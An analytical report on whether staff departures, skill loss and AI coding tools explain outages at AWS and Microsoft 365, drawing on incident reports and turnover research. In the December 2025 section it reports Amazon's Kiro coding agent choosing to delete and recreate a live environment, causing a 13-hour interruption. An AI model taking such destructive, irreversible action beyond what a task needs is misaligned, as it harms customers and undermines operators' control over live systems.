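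The library website, an invented example, shows what an experienced engineer might have contributed. Its servers stopped when a security patch filled the log of an old program. The engineer who wrote that program had left in the spring.

If the engineer had stayed, the library could have benefited before the patch went out, because the engineer might have asked how big the log would get. Nobody had written down the dependency between look-ups and the logging program. The patch itself contained no errors, so a reviewer who didn't know about the dependency could read every line without finding a problem.

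The engineer could also have shortened the three-hour search for the fault. The remaining staff probably suspected the network first, then the technician who was replacing a disk, and checked each in turn. Someone who had seen the log fill up before would have checked the log straight away.

How much knowledge a company loses depends on how many people share each piece of it. Suppose three in ten eligible employees accept a retirement offer, roughly the rate at Microsoft, and each decides independently. If only one eligible person knows about a quirk, the company has a 30 per cent chance of losing that knowledge. If two people know, the chance that both leave is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. With three people, the chance that all leave is under 3 per cent.

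With 100 such quirks, the company would lose about 30 if one person knew each, 9 if two did, or 3 if three did. But people who built a system together are often about the same age and may leave together, so the loss with two people is probably between 9 and 30 per cent. A proper handover, or asking one of the retirees to stay on call, would reduce the loss.

A small cut can therefore do a lot of damage if the people who leave know things nobody else does, while a company might cut a tenth of a well-documented team and notice little difference. So the total number of layoffs is weak evidence about what caused any particular outage.

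### What studies of staff turnover found

Microsoft researchers produced some of the best evidence that staffing affects software quality. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied Windows Vista, a 2007 operating system with more than 50 million lines of code. They recorded eight facts about the people who worked on each component, including how many engineers had worked on it and how many of those had since left the company. They used these facts to try to predict which components would fail often after release.

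Predictions based on the eight facts found 84 per cent of the failure-prone components, and about 86 per cent of the components they flagged were failure-prone. Predictions based on how complicated the code was, or how much it had changed, did worse. But the result covers all eight facts together, so it does not show how much the departures mattered. Troublesome components may also drive engineers away.

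Mockus (2010), in *Organizational Volatility and its Effects on Software Defects*, looked at departures more directly in one large commercial project. Customers were more likely to report defects in code that developers changed soon after colleagues left their part of the organisation. Mockus studied only one project, but measured defects that reached customers, which are closer to outages than what most researchers measure.

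*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault et al., 2015) examined five public projects and found that quality was lower where newcomers from outside were more active. Replacing a veteran may therefore introduce errors of its own for a while.

How long people have worked together may matter more than how experienced they are. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) studied about a thousand projects at Wipro, an Indian software company. When team members had 50 per cent more experience of working together, their projects had 19 per cent fewer defects. Experience of working together also predicted performance better than the members' individual experience did.

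If that holds elsewhere, a reorganisation could do some of the same damage as a layoff, even if nobody leaves. Microsoft moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles in the year to July 2026, according to Millward. Unlike people who have been laid off, reassigned employees are still at the company to ask when something breaks.

All four studies predate AI coding tools, and all measure defects, which usually annoy customers rather than cause outages. If losing familiar colleagues undid the improvement found at Wipro, defects would rise from 81 back to 100, or by about 23 per cent. That would be a serious problem for a company, but outages are so rare that nobody would notice a change of that size from six bad days in November.

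### Fading skill among those who stay

A company could keep all its engineers and still lose experience if they stopped practising. Allen made a similar point when he wrote that engineers who lean on AI lose their sharpness. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who monitor automated factories and aircraft.

Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it more reliably than a person. They leave the person to do whatever they could not automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But taking over requires skills that people keep up through practice, and an operator who has spent years watching an automatic process has had little practice running it. Taking over is also harder than running the process on an ordinary day, because something has already gone wrong.

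Bainbridge also pointed out that even well-motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that almost never changes. An engineer who has approved a long run of good AI-written changes is in a similar position when a bad one arrives.

Bainbridge argued that the first automated plants worked well partly because their operators had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. Software companies in 2026 are still in the first generation, since most of their senior engineers learned to program before language models could do it for them. By her reasoning, we should expect the worst effects later, when people who have always used AI are in charge of repairs.

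Experiments partly support her. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automatic systems. Most of the pilots' skill at scanning the instruments and handling the controls was intact, even if they rarely flew manually. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the autopilot flew did worse at these tasks.

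Someone repairing an outage may write almost no code. Most of the work is reading logs, guessing at causes and ruling them out. An engineer who no longer follows what the system does has therefore lost much more than one who has forgotten some programming syntax, which a model can supply.

Experienced doctors might lose skill within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied specialists at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months after it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients when working without it. The clinics did not assign AI at random, however, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain some of the drop.

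*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the closest experiment on programmers. Fifty-two software engineers, most of them fairly junior, worked on a task using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had done. Those with AI averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

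Scores varied widely with how participants used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole task tended to score below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain things, or questioned the code it gave them, scored 65 per cent or more, about as well as people who worked without it. The groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the more curious engineers may have been better at learning anyway. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious reason to want this result.

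The experiment tested how people learn something new, so it is good evidence that an engineer who lets AI write a new service will understand that service less well. It provides little evidence on whether someone who has run a payment system since 2005 gets worse at it after a year with an AI assistant. The evidence from the Polish clinics suggests that this could happen, but finding growths on a screen is a narrower skill than diagnosing a failed network.

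*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites work by Joyner and colleagues (2024) suggesting that people who lose skill through AI may not notice. If so, surveys that ask engineers whether they are getting worse will miss some of the decline, and Allen may be unusual in having noticed his own.

### What AI can do in place of a veteran

AI can also make up for lost experience, particularly in finding faults. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built a tool that reads the details of a new incident and lists the recent code changes most likely to have caused it. The company reported in *Leveraging AI for Efficient Incident Response* (2024) that, in tests on past incidents, the tool's top five suggestions included the true cause 42 per cent of the time. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a system that sorts incidents by cause and reported an accuracy of up to 77 per cent on a year of real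 cases.

If Meta's success rate applied at the library, and a correct list saved two hours while a wrong one wasted half an hour, the average saving would be 0.42 × 120 − 0.58 × 30, or 33 minutes per incident. Both tools date from 2024, and models have become far more capable since, so a current tool would probably do better. But these tools do best on failures that resemble earlier ones, and a large outage is often a combination of faults that nobody has seen before. Meta's tool looked for recent changes, so it might have pointed to the library's patch but not to the old logging program.

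Newer models can find old defects directly. AI helped uncover old PHP flaws that many experienced programmers had missed. If someone had asked a good model what would happen if look-ups became a thousand times more common, it might well have spotted that the log would fill and the servers would stop. The library's veteran engineer had known about the log for years and never fixed it.

A model cannot recover knowledge that no file contains, such as a supplier's warning over the phone or an engineer's reason for leaving a setting alone. Companies differ widely in how much of this knowledge they have written down. One that keeps thorough records of past failures can search them with AI and may hardly miss a retired engineer. An investigator could therefore ask where the decisive clue in each November outage was found. Better tools might have found it sooner if it was in an old incident report,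 but if only someone who had left remembered it, the company had lost something that AI could not replace.

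## Amazon's failures and what they show

Critics had applied both parts of the replacement explanation to Amazon well before November 2026. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a very large outage in October 2025, they said AWS had lost the engineers who could have fixed the problem quickly. A few months later, news reports linked several smaller failures to AI coding tools. Amazon has accepted that an AI tool played a part in one of these smaller failures, but not that AI-written code was at fault in any of them.

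### The October 2025 outage

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. It took down AWS's most important cluster of data centres, in Northern Virginia, and disrupted hundreds of companies and apps, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon’s AWS Shows Signs of Weakness as Rivals Charge Ahead* (2025).

The cause, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, was a latent defect in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive requests. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently, so that the others can carry on if one breaks. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

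1. One enactor picks up plan 5, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts to install it. It runs into unusually long delays.
2. The planner keeps writing plans, and a second enactor quickly installs plan 50.
3. The slow enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main entry and replaces plan 50 with plan 5. It had checked only once, at the start, so it doesn't notice that plan 5 is now out of date.
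4. The second enactor tidies up by deleting very old plans, including plan 5. That removes every address for the database, and leaves the system unable to install a new plan.

Programmers call this a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in an unlucky order. People have made such mistakes for decades. AWS did not disclose who wrote the software or when, so a language model could have written it, but there is no evidence that one did. AWS also did not report any recent change that triggered the defect, and the start of the outage can be explained without a hurried patch or a badly reviewed release.

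Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. Most of the remaining delay came from EC2, the service through which AWS rents out servers. Servers already running kept working, but customers could not reliably start new ones. The program that manages AWS's physical machines has to check in with each of them every few minutes, and those checks needed DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to re-establish contact with so many machines that its attempts expired before it could finish them. It put them back in the queue and made no progress.

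| Stage | Pacific time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | 11:48 p.m. to 12:38 a.m. | 50 min |
| Restoring the addresses | 12:38 to 2:25 a.m. | 1 h 47 min |
| Finding a way to clear the queue | 2:25 to 4:14 a.m. | 1 h 49 min |
| Limiting new work and restarting machines | 4:14 to 5:28 a.m. | 1 h 14 min |
| Clearing a backlog of network settings | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min |
| Gradually lifting limits on customers' requests | 10:36 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 3 h 14 min |
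| Restoring the last services | 1:50 to 2:20 p.m. | 30 min |

The backlog also caused AWS's automatic health checks to test new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks marked healthy servers as faulty and took them out of use. Monitoring systems detected this at 6:52 a.m., and engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36.

### Would veterans have repaired it sooner?

Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter *Last Week in AWS*, argued in The Register that the outage exposed a shortage of veteran engineers at AWS. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* reports his argument alongside the growing use of AI to write code, and adds that AI does not supply experience. According to The A.V. Club's *AWS outage puts a spotlight on Amazon's AI-related layoffs*, Quinn cited high staff turnover and resentment of Amazon's return-to-office policy as well as layoffs. An engineer who resigned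 to avoid commuting would be just as hard to replace, but AI would not have caused the departure.

The timeline partly supports Quinn. AWS acknowledged that when the queue jammed, the engineers had "no established operational recovery procedure", and they tried several remedies before finding one that worked. Someone who knows a system well is most useful when there are no instructions to follow. If the jam had never happened before, the people who had left would not have seen it either, but they might have understood the design better and thought of restarting the machines sooner.

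Finding the fault and a way to clear the queue took 2 hours 39 minutes, about 18 per cent of the outage, which is a rough limit on the time veterans might have saved. Including the time spent restoring the addresses raises the share to just over 30 per cent. The true saving could have been larger, because an earlier fix would have left a smaller backlog and veterans might also have spotted the trouble with the health checks sooner. But some of AWS's internal tools had failed along with the database, which would have slowed anyone down.

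Taking fifty minutes to find the fault is not obviously slow for a failure on this scale. AWS's remedies were all technical. It turned off the address software worldwide until it could fix the defect, and planned new tests of the recovery process and better limits on incoming work. The lack of staffing measures is only weak evidence against Quinn, since a company would rarely announce them in a technical report.

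Amazon cut more than 27,000 employees in 2022 and 2023, about 14,000 corporate staff in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon announced the October cuts on the 28th, eight days after the outage, and they mostly affected middle managers. Only departures before the outage could have slowed the repair, and these figures do not show how many of those people were senior AWS engineers.

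It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the cuts. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that AI would let the company manage with fewer people. He attributed the October cuts to culture, saying Amazon had grown too fast during the pandemic. Another company memo cited "transformative technology". Amazon also expected to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, so it had the same financial reason as Microsoft to save on salaries.

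Some Amazon engineers blamed the job cuts for a rise in the number of "Sev2" incidents their teams were handling, which need a rapid response to prevent an outage, the Financial Times reported. Amazon disputed that the cuts had increased outages. The engineers were well placed to notice a heavier workload, but having fewer people could mean more incidents per person even if the total had not risen. Comparing the daily number of incidents across the company before and after the cuts would help to settle the dispute.

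### An AI agent deletes a working system

In mid-December 2025, customers in parts of mainland China lost access to a tool that shows their AWS spending. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources and settings the tool ran on.

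Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", but did not deny that Kiro had made the changes. GeekWire reported that the reply was unusually pointed for Amazon. The company called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said that only one service in one of 39 regions was affected and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

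Amazon argued that a person or any other tool with the same permissions could have caused the same problem. That is true, but the problem required both the excessive access engineers had given Kiro and Kiro's choice to delete a working system instead of making the changes in a less destructive way. An engineer might have hesitated before deleting it, although engineers have also deleted working systems by mistake.

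The newspaper reported at least two AWS incidents involving AI coding tools. Amazon's published reply called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but the Financial Times later reported that Amazon said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be accurate if something failed inside the company without disrupting customers.

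The December incident shows that an AI agent can break a live service even at a company very experienced in running them. It does not show that AI-written code is faulty, because the reported harm came from deleting the environment. The incident most closely fits the unread-code version of the replacement explanation, in which a person lets an AI's change through without checking it properly. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems, which fits that reading.

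### "High blast radius"

Amazon's shopping website failed repeatedly in early March 2026. Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders on 2 March, when the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and another 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The 5 March outage lasted nearly six hours. Roytburg reported four high-severity incidents in one week.

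Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the website's technology, devoted a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the problem. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) described reports that the meeting was mandatory. The Financial Times said, more mildly, that Treadwell asked staff to attend a meeting that was normally optional. Amazon called the meeting a routine review.

A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. Blast radius is an engineering term for how much of a system, or how many of its users, a single failure can affect. In the example of the invented library website, the library tried its patch on one of four servers, so an immediate fault could have stopped only that server. If it had installed the patch on all four at once, the same fault would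 have taken down the whole site.

A company can reduce the harm from mistakes without making fewer of them. Ten faulty changes that each affect 5 per cent of shoppers for an hour disrupt as many shopper-hours as one that affects half of them for an hour. The term "blast radius" does not indicate who made the mistake. The note mentioned AI-assisted changes and a high blast radius together, but that does not establish that AI caused the failures to spread.

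The note also listed new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, wrote that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Managers may have decided that the reference was wrong or embarrassing, but we can't tell which from the deletion alone.

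Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the error do more damage than it should have.

This incident is more relevant to the replacement explanation than to the dispute over who wrote the code. An engineer who might once have asked a colleague asked an AI tool, which relied on an outdated page. A veteran might have known the page was outdated, but the engineer could also have made the same mistake by reading it without AI. Amazon has not disclosed whether anyone who knew the page was wrong had left. It would help to know who used to maintain the page and whether that person still worked there.

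### What Amazon accepted and what it changed

| Incident | AI tool involved, according to Amazon | AI-written code at fault, according to Amazon | Cause Amazon gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, AWS | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A race condition in software that manages addresses |
| December 2025, AWS cost tool | Not denied, but "not AI" as the cause | No | Misconfigured access controls |
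| March 2026, one website incident | Yes | No | An engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool |
| March 2026, the other website incidents | No | No | Separate operational problems |

Amazon did not say which of the March incidents involved the wiki. It attributed the six-hour outage to an erroneous "software code deployment" (a release of new code). Roytburg's headline says the website crashed because of the AI tool's advice, but the advice may have caused one of the smaller incidents instead.

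Amazon's denial about AI-written code is specific, and its engineers could check it against their records. But Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Even if we accept the denial, it covers only about a week of outages. The deleted reference was to a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, so there could be earlier incidents that the denial doesn't cover.

One AI-related incident out of four does not show that AI made the website less reliable. That depends on how much of the work involved AI, which Amazon did not publish, and four incidents are too few to estimate the effect in either direction.

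According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said only that it had updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident.

Roytburg, citing CNBC, also reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag described a 90-day "code safety reset". Amazon may have made releases stricter for everyone working on critical systems. That would fit its denial that it had singled out users of AI, but not the Financial Times' account of the approval rule.

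Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the March failures as a lesson in how companies should govern AI. This is sensible because a company can limit what agents may do, keep its documentation current and release changes gradually without first settling whether AI makes more mistakes than people. This reading also implies that a better-governed company could use the same tools with fewer failures.

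### AWS in November 2026

AWS had three known incidents in the first half of November. On 6 November, customers in Oregon had trouble starting new servers. On 11 November, the same thing happened in Tokyo, mostly in one availability zone, a group of data centres designed to fail separately from the others in its region. The third, on 15 November, affected network connections in Northern Virginia, as well as sign-ins and the creation of new accounts. *AWS meldet Verbindungsprobleme in der Region US-EAST-1* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported it within 20 minutes.

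None of the three incidents has a known public explanation. In its first updates on the Northern Virginia incident, collected by outages.live, AWS said only that it was investigating. Nothing ties the incidents to AI-written code, the loss of particular engineers or a security patch. AWS is also not among the failures that Allen names as related.

The lack of an explanation is not suspicious in itself, because the November incidents may have been too small to require one. AWS promises a public summary when an incident has a broad and significant effect on customers and disables a significant share of a service, or follows a total power failure or major network failure. The October 2025 outage clearly qualified.

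These outages had some things in common with the earlier cases, but many different faults can produce the same symptoms, including a broken network link or a shortage of working machines. The October 2025 outage also happened in Northern Virginia, and the same sign-in service failed both times. The trouble in Oregon and Tokyo resembled the earlier difficulty customers had starting new servers. Kiro was among the services that failed on 15 November, but that doesn't show that it caused the outage.

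AWS was using AI to write software by then. On 11 November, the day of the Tokyo incident, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) announced a program written entirely by AI agents. An emulator imitates AWS on a programmer's own computer, so an error in it would not take down the cloud service. The announcement shows that AWS was willing to have AI write a whole program, but not how much AI-written code was running in Oregon, Tokyo or Northern Virginia.

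AWS's worst failures of 2026 followed drone strikes on its data centres in the Middle East and had nothing to do with code. Haranas reports that water used to fight the fires also damaged some equipment, and AWS later said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain.

The December and March incidents make it credible that an AI agent with too much access could damage a live system at AWS, or that an engineer there could act on bad advice from an AI tool. We can't infer from them how likely either failure was by November 2026. AWS had added peer review after the Kiro incident, which should have lowered the risk, but it may also have been giving agents much more work. The March failures are even less direct evidence, because they happened on the shopping website and Amazon says AWS was not involved.

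An investigation of the Tokyo outage could start by checking whether the affected zone had a physical fault or had just received new software. Trouble concentrated in one zone could mean either, since cloud companies often install a change in one zone first to limit the damage if it fails. If it was new software, the next step would be to check AWS's records of that change.

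## The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft has published far more about its outage than AWS has about its November incidents. The preliminary report it gave customers on 15 November and the final one on 20 November explain in some detail how the failure began, spread and ended. They are less useful for testing the replacement explanation, which depends on who or what wrote the faulty code, who reviewed it, and who was there to repair it.

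### The July change

People reach Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services through gateway servers, which pass each request to the right service. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on these servers, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The fix changed Windows, which the gateways run on, but Microsoft made it only for the gateways, so ordinary Windows computers never received it. It ran for more than three months without causing any trouble that Microsoft noticed.

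The fix had a defect that caused "lock contention inside an internal Windows process", as Microsoft put it in the preliminary report. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reproduces the passage from The Register.

A server's processor has many cores, each of which can work on a different request. Sometimes several cores need to change the same data, such as a list of open connections, and could corrupt it by doing so at once. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which a core takes before changing the data and releases afterward. Any other core that needs the data waits until the lock is released. Contention means that many cores are waiting for the same lock.

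Suppose each request takes a core one millisecond, including 0.02 milliseconds holding the lock. Only one core can hold the lock at a time, so the server can handle at most 50,000 requests a second, however many cores it has.

- A test server with 16 cores can handle at most 16,000 requests a second. Even then the lock is in use only 32 per cent of the time, so the cores rarely wait and the test passes.
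- A newer server with 64 cores could handle 64,000 requests a second without the lock. At 40,000 a second the lock is in use 80 per cent of the time and the server copes. Above 50,000, requests arrive faster than the lock allows and a queue forms.

The queue can make the server slower. Waiting cores may keep checking whether the lock is free, which uses processor time and delays the core that holds it, and every waiting request uses memory. If these delays lengthen each use of the lock to 0.03 milliseconds, the server's limit falls to about 33,000 requests a second. It can no longer keep up with the 40,000 it handled before, so the queue grows until the server stops responding.

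These numbers are invented, but Microsoft described the same pattern. The defect used up the gateways' processor time and memory, and it was worse on newer machines with more cores. "Our load testing tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores," the company wrote. The tests also failed to reproduce customers' mix of traffic, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026).

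### From one server to four in five

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: Teams traffic had moved to the gateways used by Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook; some of the gateways' capacity was out of service; and North American traffic was at its peak.

Teams traffic moved at roughly 8:20 p.m. Eastern time on 11 November, about 15 hours before the outage. Office Watch describes the move as automatic and routine. The gateways then carried both services through Asia's working day and most of Europe's. They began to fail at 11:20 a.m. Eastern, when North American offices were busy too.

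Nearly 14 per cent of the gateways' capacity was missing by then. If there had been 100 equal servers, the remaining 86 would each have carried about 16 per cent more traffic than usual. Microsoft wrote that this loss would not have caused an outage by itself, and that even all three conditions together were within the normal range. This implies that there would have been no outage without the defect.

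When the first servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic controls redirected their requests to working servers. This is normally the right response, but it triggered the same defect in the healthy servers. EconoTimes reports that the extra load came from this rerouting, not from a rise in overall traffic. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. If 80 of 100 servers failed, each of the remaining 20 would receive five times its usual share of requests.

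Two other weaknesses made the outage larger. First, the barriers between regions failed to stop it from spreading around the world. The headline summary of *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists this failed containment as one of three main causes, along with the bug and the reduced capacity. Second, Microsoft could move Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps away from the affected gateways, but Exchange Online's email traffic was too large to move. As a result, most people could still use Teams chats and meetings, but most could not open their mailboxes.

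### Why the repair took a day

Restarting the servers did not help because the backlog of traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for a failure this broad.

The company's usual ways of undoing a change were no use either, because the change was months old. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who posted a shortened report on X, named three of them in a passage quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*:

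- **Rollback** was impractical because by November the recent versions probably all contained the defect. Going back to June would have meant losing every other change made since.
- **Flighting**, or gradual release, lets engineers stop a change before it spreads. This change had long since reached the whole fleet.
- **Feature flags** are switches that turn off a piece of code without a new release. Teams often remove a flag once a change seems safe, though it is unclear whether this one ever had a flag.

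Engineers instead wrote an update that restored the earlier Windows code in the part that had failed. They installed it in batches, starting with Asia and the Pacific, then Europe. The times below come from Office Watch's account and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report.

| Stage | Eastern time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the defect and preparing the repair | 11:20 a.m. to 2:20 a.m. | 15 h |
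| Installing it until webmail worked worldwide | 2:20 to 9:17 a.m. | 6 h 57 min |
| Restoring the remaining services | 9:17 to 11:10 a.m. | 1 h 53 min |
| Clearing delayed email and watching for trouble | 11:10 a.m. to 11:15 p.m. | 12 h 5 min |

Many customers got their email back well before the outage officially ended. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports that messages began to arrive again at about 10:00 GMT (5 a.m. Eastern time), after nearly 18 hours.

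### How Microsoft's account changed

Microsoft gave four accounts of the cause in eight days. On the first day it could only describe a symptom, that servers were failing their health checks, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft 365 Outage Disrupts Outlook, Exchange Online and Teams* (2026).

| Date | Where the fault came from | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Servers failing health checks, cause under investigation | Not yet known |
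| 13 November | An "earlier network capacity upgrade" | A "recent network change" |
| 15 November | A July fix for the gateway servers | The Teams move, and nearly 14 per cent of capacity lost to an unrelated issue the day before |
| 20 November | A latent Windows defect in a configuration Exchange Online uses | The Teams move, capacity reduced by planned maintenance, and peak North American traffic |

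The "recent network change" was probably the Teams move. The "capacity upgrade" is harder to match to the later reports, which describe a fix. That fix may have been part of a project to add capacity. Or Microsoft may have meant the newer servers with more cores, which a company would buy to add capacity and which the defect affected most.

The stated reason for the missing capacity also changed, from an "unrelated" problem to planned maintenance. These could both be true, since maintenance may have taken the servers out of use and a problem on 11 November may have delayed their return. Microsoft said in the preliminary report that the capacity was already being brought back. The difference still matters when judging the company's decisions, because Microsoft chose when to do the maintenance.

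Office Watch told readers on 16 November that no email had been lost. Six days later, Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quoted the technology site Neowin as saying that, according to the final report, some messages never reached their recipients.

Early accounts of a large failure often contain mistakes. These corrections mostly made Microsoft look worse, because planned maintenance is more embarrassing than an unrelated fault and undelivered email is worse than late email. That is some reason to trust the final report, at least on the points it covers.

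### "Not related to cyber or AI / agents"

Microsoft's best-known statement about AI and the outage came on 13 November, before either report. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) quotes the company as calling the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". This probably means that no AI system contributed to the failure as it happened, either by changing the gateways' settings or by flooding them with requests. It doesn't necessarily rule out a programmer's use of AI to write the July fix. Since the statement also mentions "cyber", Microsoft seems to have been answering people who suspected that hackers or a misbehaving agent had brought the service down.

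The timing of the statement helps a little in judging what Microsoft knew. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reported it almost 24 hours into the outage, when engineers had been installing the repair for several hours, so they must have known which code was at fault. Looking up who had submitted that code would have taken minutes. Finding out whether that person had used AI could have taken longer, and was hardly urgent while customers were still without email.

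The statement is therefore good evidence that no agent broke the gateways, but weaker evidence about who wrote the code. In it, the company also blamed a capacity upgrade that does not clearly appear in the later reports, which suggests that the company wrote the statement before it had settled on an explanation.

Microsoft has made no known public statement about who or what wrote the July fix, how many people reviewed it, or how closely they read it. It also had not disclosed the fix's purpose when Grantham-Philips and colleagues wrote, five days after the final report. Microsoft could answer most of these questions by publishing the record of that change.

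### Who wrote the fix, and who read it

The faulty-code version of the replacement explanation holds only if a language model wrote the lines that failed. That is possible, since the fix dates from July 2026, when programmers everywhere were using AI heavily. The date therefore doesn't rule out AI authorship, as a 2010 date would.

If Microsoft were like the invented company where AI writes 60 per cent of changes and AI's changes fail 1.5 times as often as human-written ones, there would be a 23 per cent chance that AI's higher failure rate caused the outage.

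Even 23 per cent may be too high for this defect. Lock contention is an old problem that experienced programmers often cause. It is hard to notice because the code gives correct answers and only slows down under load. AI may also have written a smaller share of changes deep inside an operating system, where an error can do a lot of damage, than of ordinary business software. But the failure rate of 1.5 is a guess, and AI might do worse on code whose behaviour depends on the hardware.

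The unread-code version can be true only if a reviewer approved the fix with little attention and careful reading would have revealed the problem. Reading could have helped more here than at the invented library, where the patch had no errors to find. A lock is visible in the code, and a reviewer who knew the gateways might have asked how often each core would need it and what would happen on the largest machines.

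Microsoft considers the Teams move, the missing capacity and the peak in traffic normal, so the reviewer would not have had to predict the events of 12 November. It would have been enough to ask whether the fix could cope with a busy day on new hardware. To find out, the reviewer would have had to ask for another test, because the answer depends on how long each core holds the lock and how many requests arrive, which can't be determined by reading alone.

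The load test therefore mattered more than the code review. If Microsoft had tested the fix on its newest servers at full load, it might have found the defect no matter how carelessly the code was reviewed or whether a person or a model wrote it. The test would also have needed realistic traffic, so better hardware alone might not have been enough.

### Whether experienced engineers would have helped

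Long-serving engineers could have made a difference in July or in November. In July, one of them might have known that the test machines no longer resembled the ones in use, and insisted on a better test. About 3,000 long-serving employees took voluntary retirement between April and June, shortly before the fix began to go out. The timing is consistent with the claim that losing experienced staff contributed to the outage, but nobody has shown that any of those who left worked on the gateways or their tests.

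In November the best opportunity to save time was in the first 15 hours, which made up 63 per cent of the outage. At AWS in October 2025, finding the fault and a way to clear the queue took only about 18 per cent of the outage. But a veteran's memory helps most with the search for the cause, and Microsoft's engineers also had to write a change to Windows, build it and check that it would not make things worse.

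If that search took half of the 15 hours and veterans would have done it in half the time, they would have saved 3 hours 45 minutes, and the outage would still have lasted about 20 hours. A veteran who recognised the defect within minutes would have saved more, but that is less likely because the bug had never caused an outage, so there was no earlier case to remember.

There were clues that experienced people might have used. The newest servers should have been among the worst affected. An engineer would expect the opposite if the machines were simply short of power, so this pattern would have suggested contention. Microsoft had also posted at 10:40 a.m. Eastern time that it was investigating trouble with Teams in North America, 40 minutes before the official start of the email outage. The two services were sharing gateways that day. Millward reports that Microsoft declared the Teams problem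 fully mitigated at 12:09 p.m., when email had already been failing for 49 minutes. The Teams problem may have been an early sign of the same failure, though Microsoft's timeline puts the start of the outage later.

Someone had to find the right data among Microsoft's scattered tracking systems to notice either clue. A veteran might have found it sooner, but a single screen listing failed servers by model would have shown a newcomer the same clue.

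### Neglected tests and safeguards

The neglect version fits the reports better than the others do, because several of Microsoft's safeguards had fallen behind the service they protected:

- The load tests concentrated on weaker machines than the ones that failed.
- The barriers between regions did not contain the failure.
- The automatic recovery could not deal with so many unresponsive servers.
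- Email had no other route when its gateways failed.

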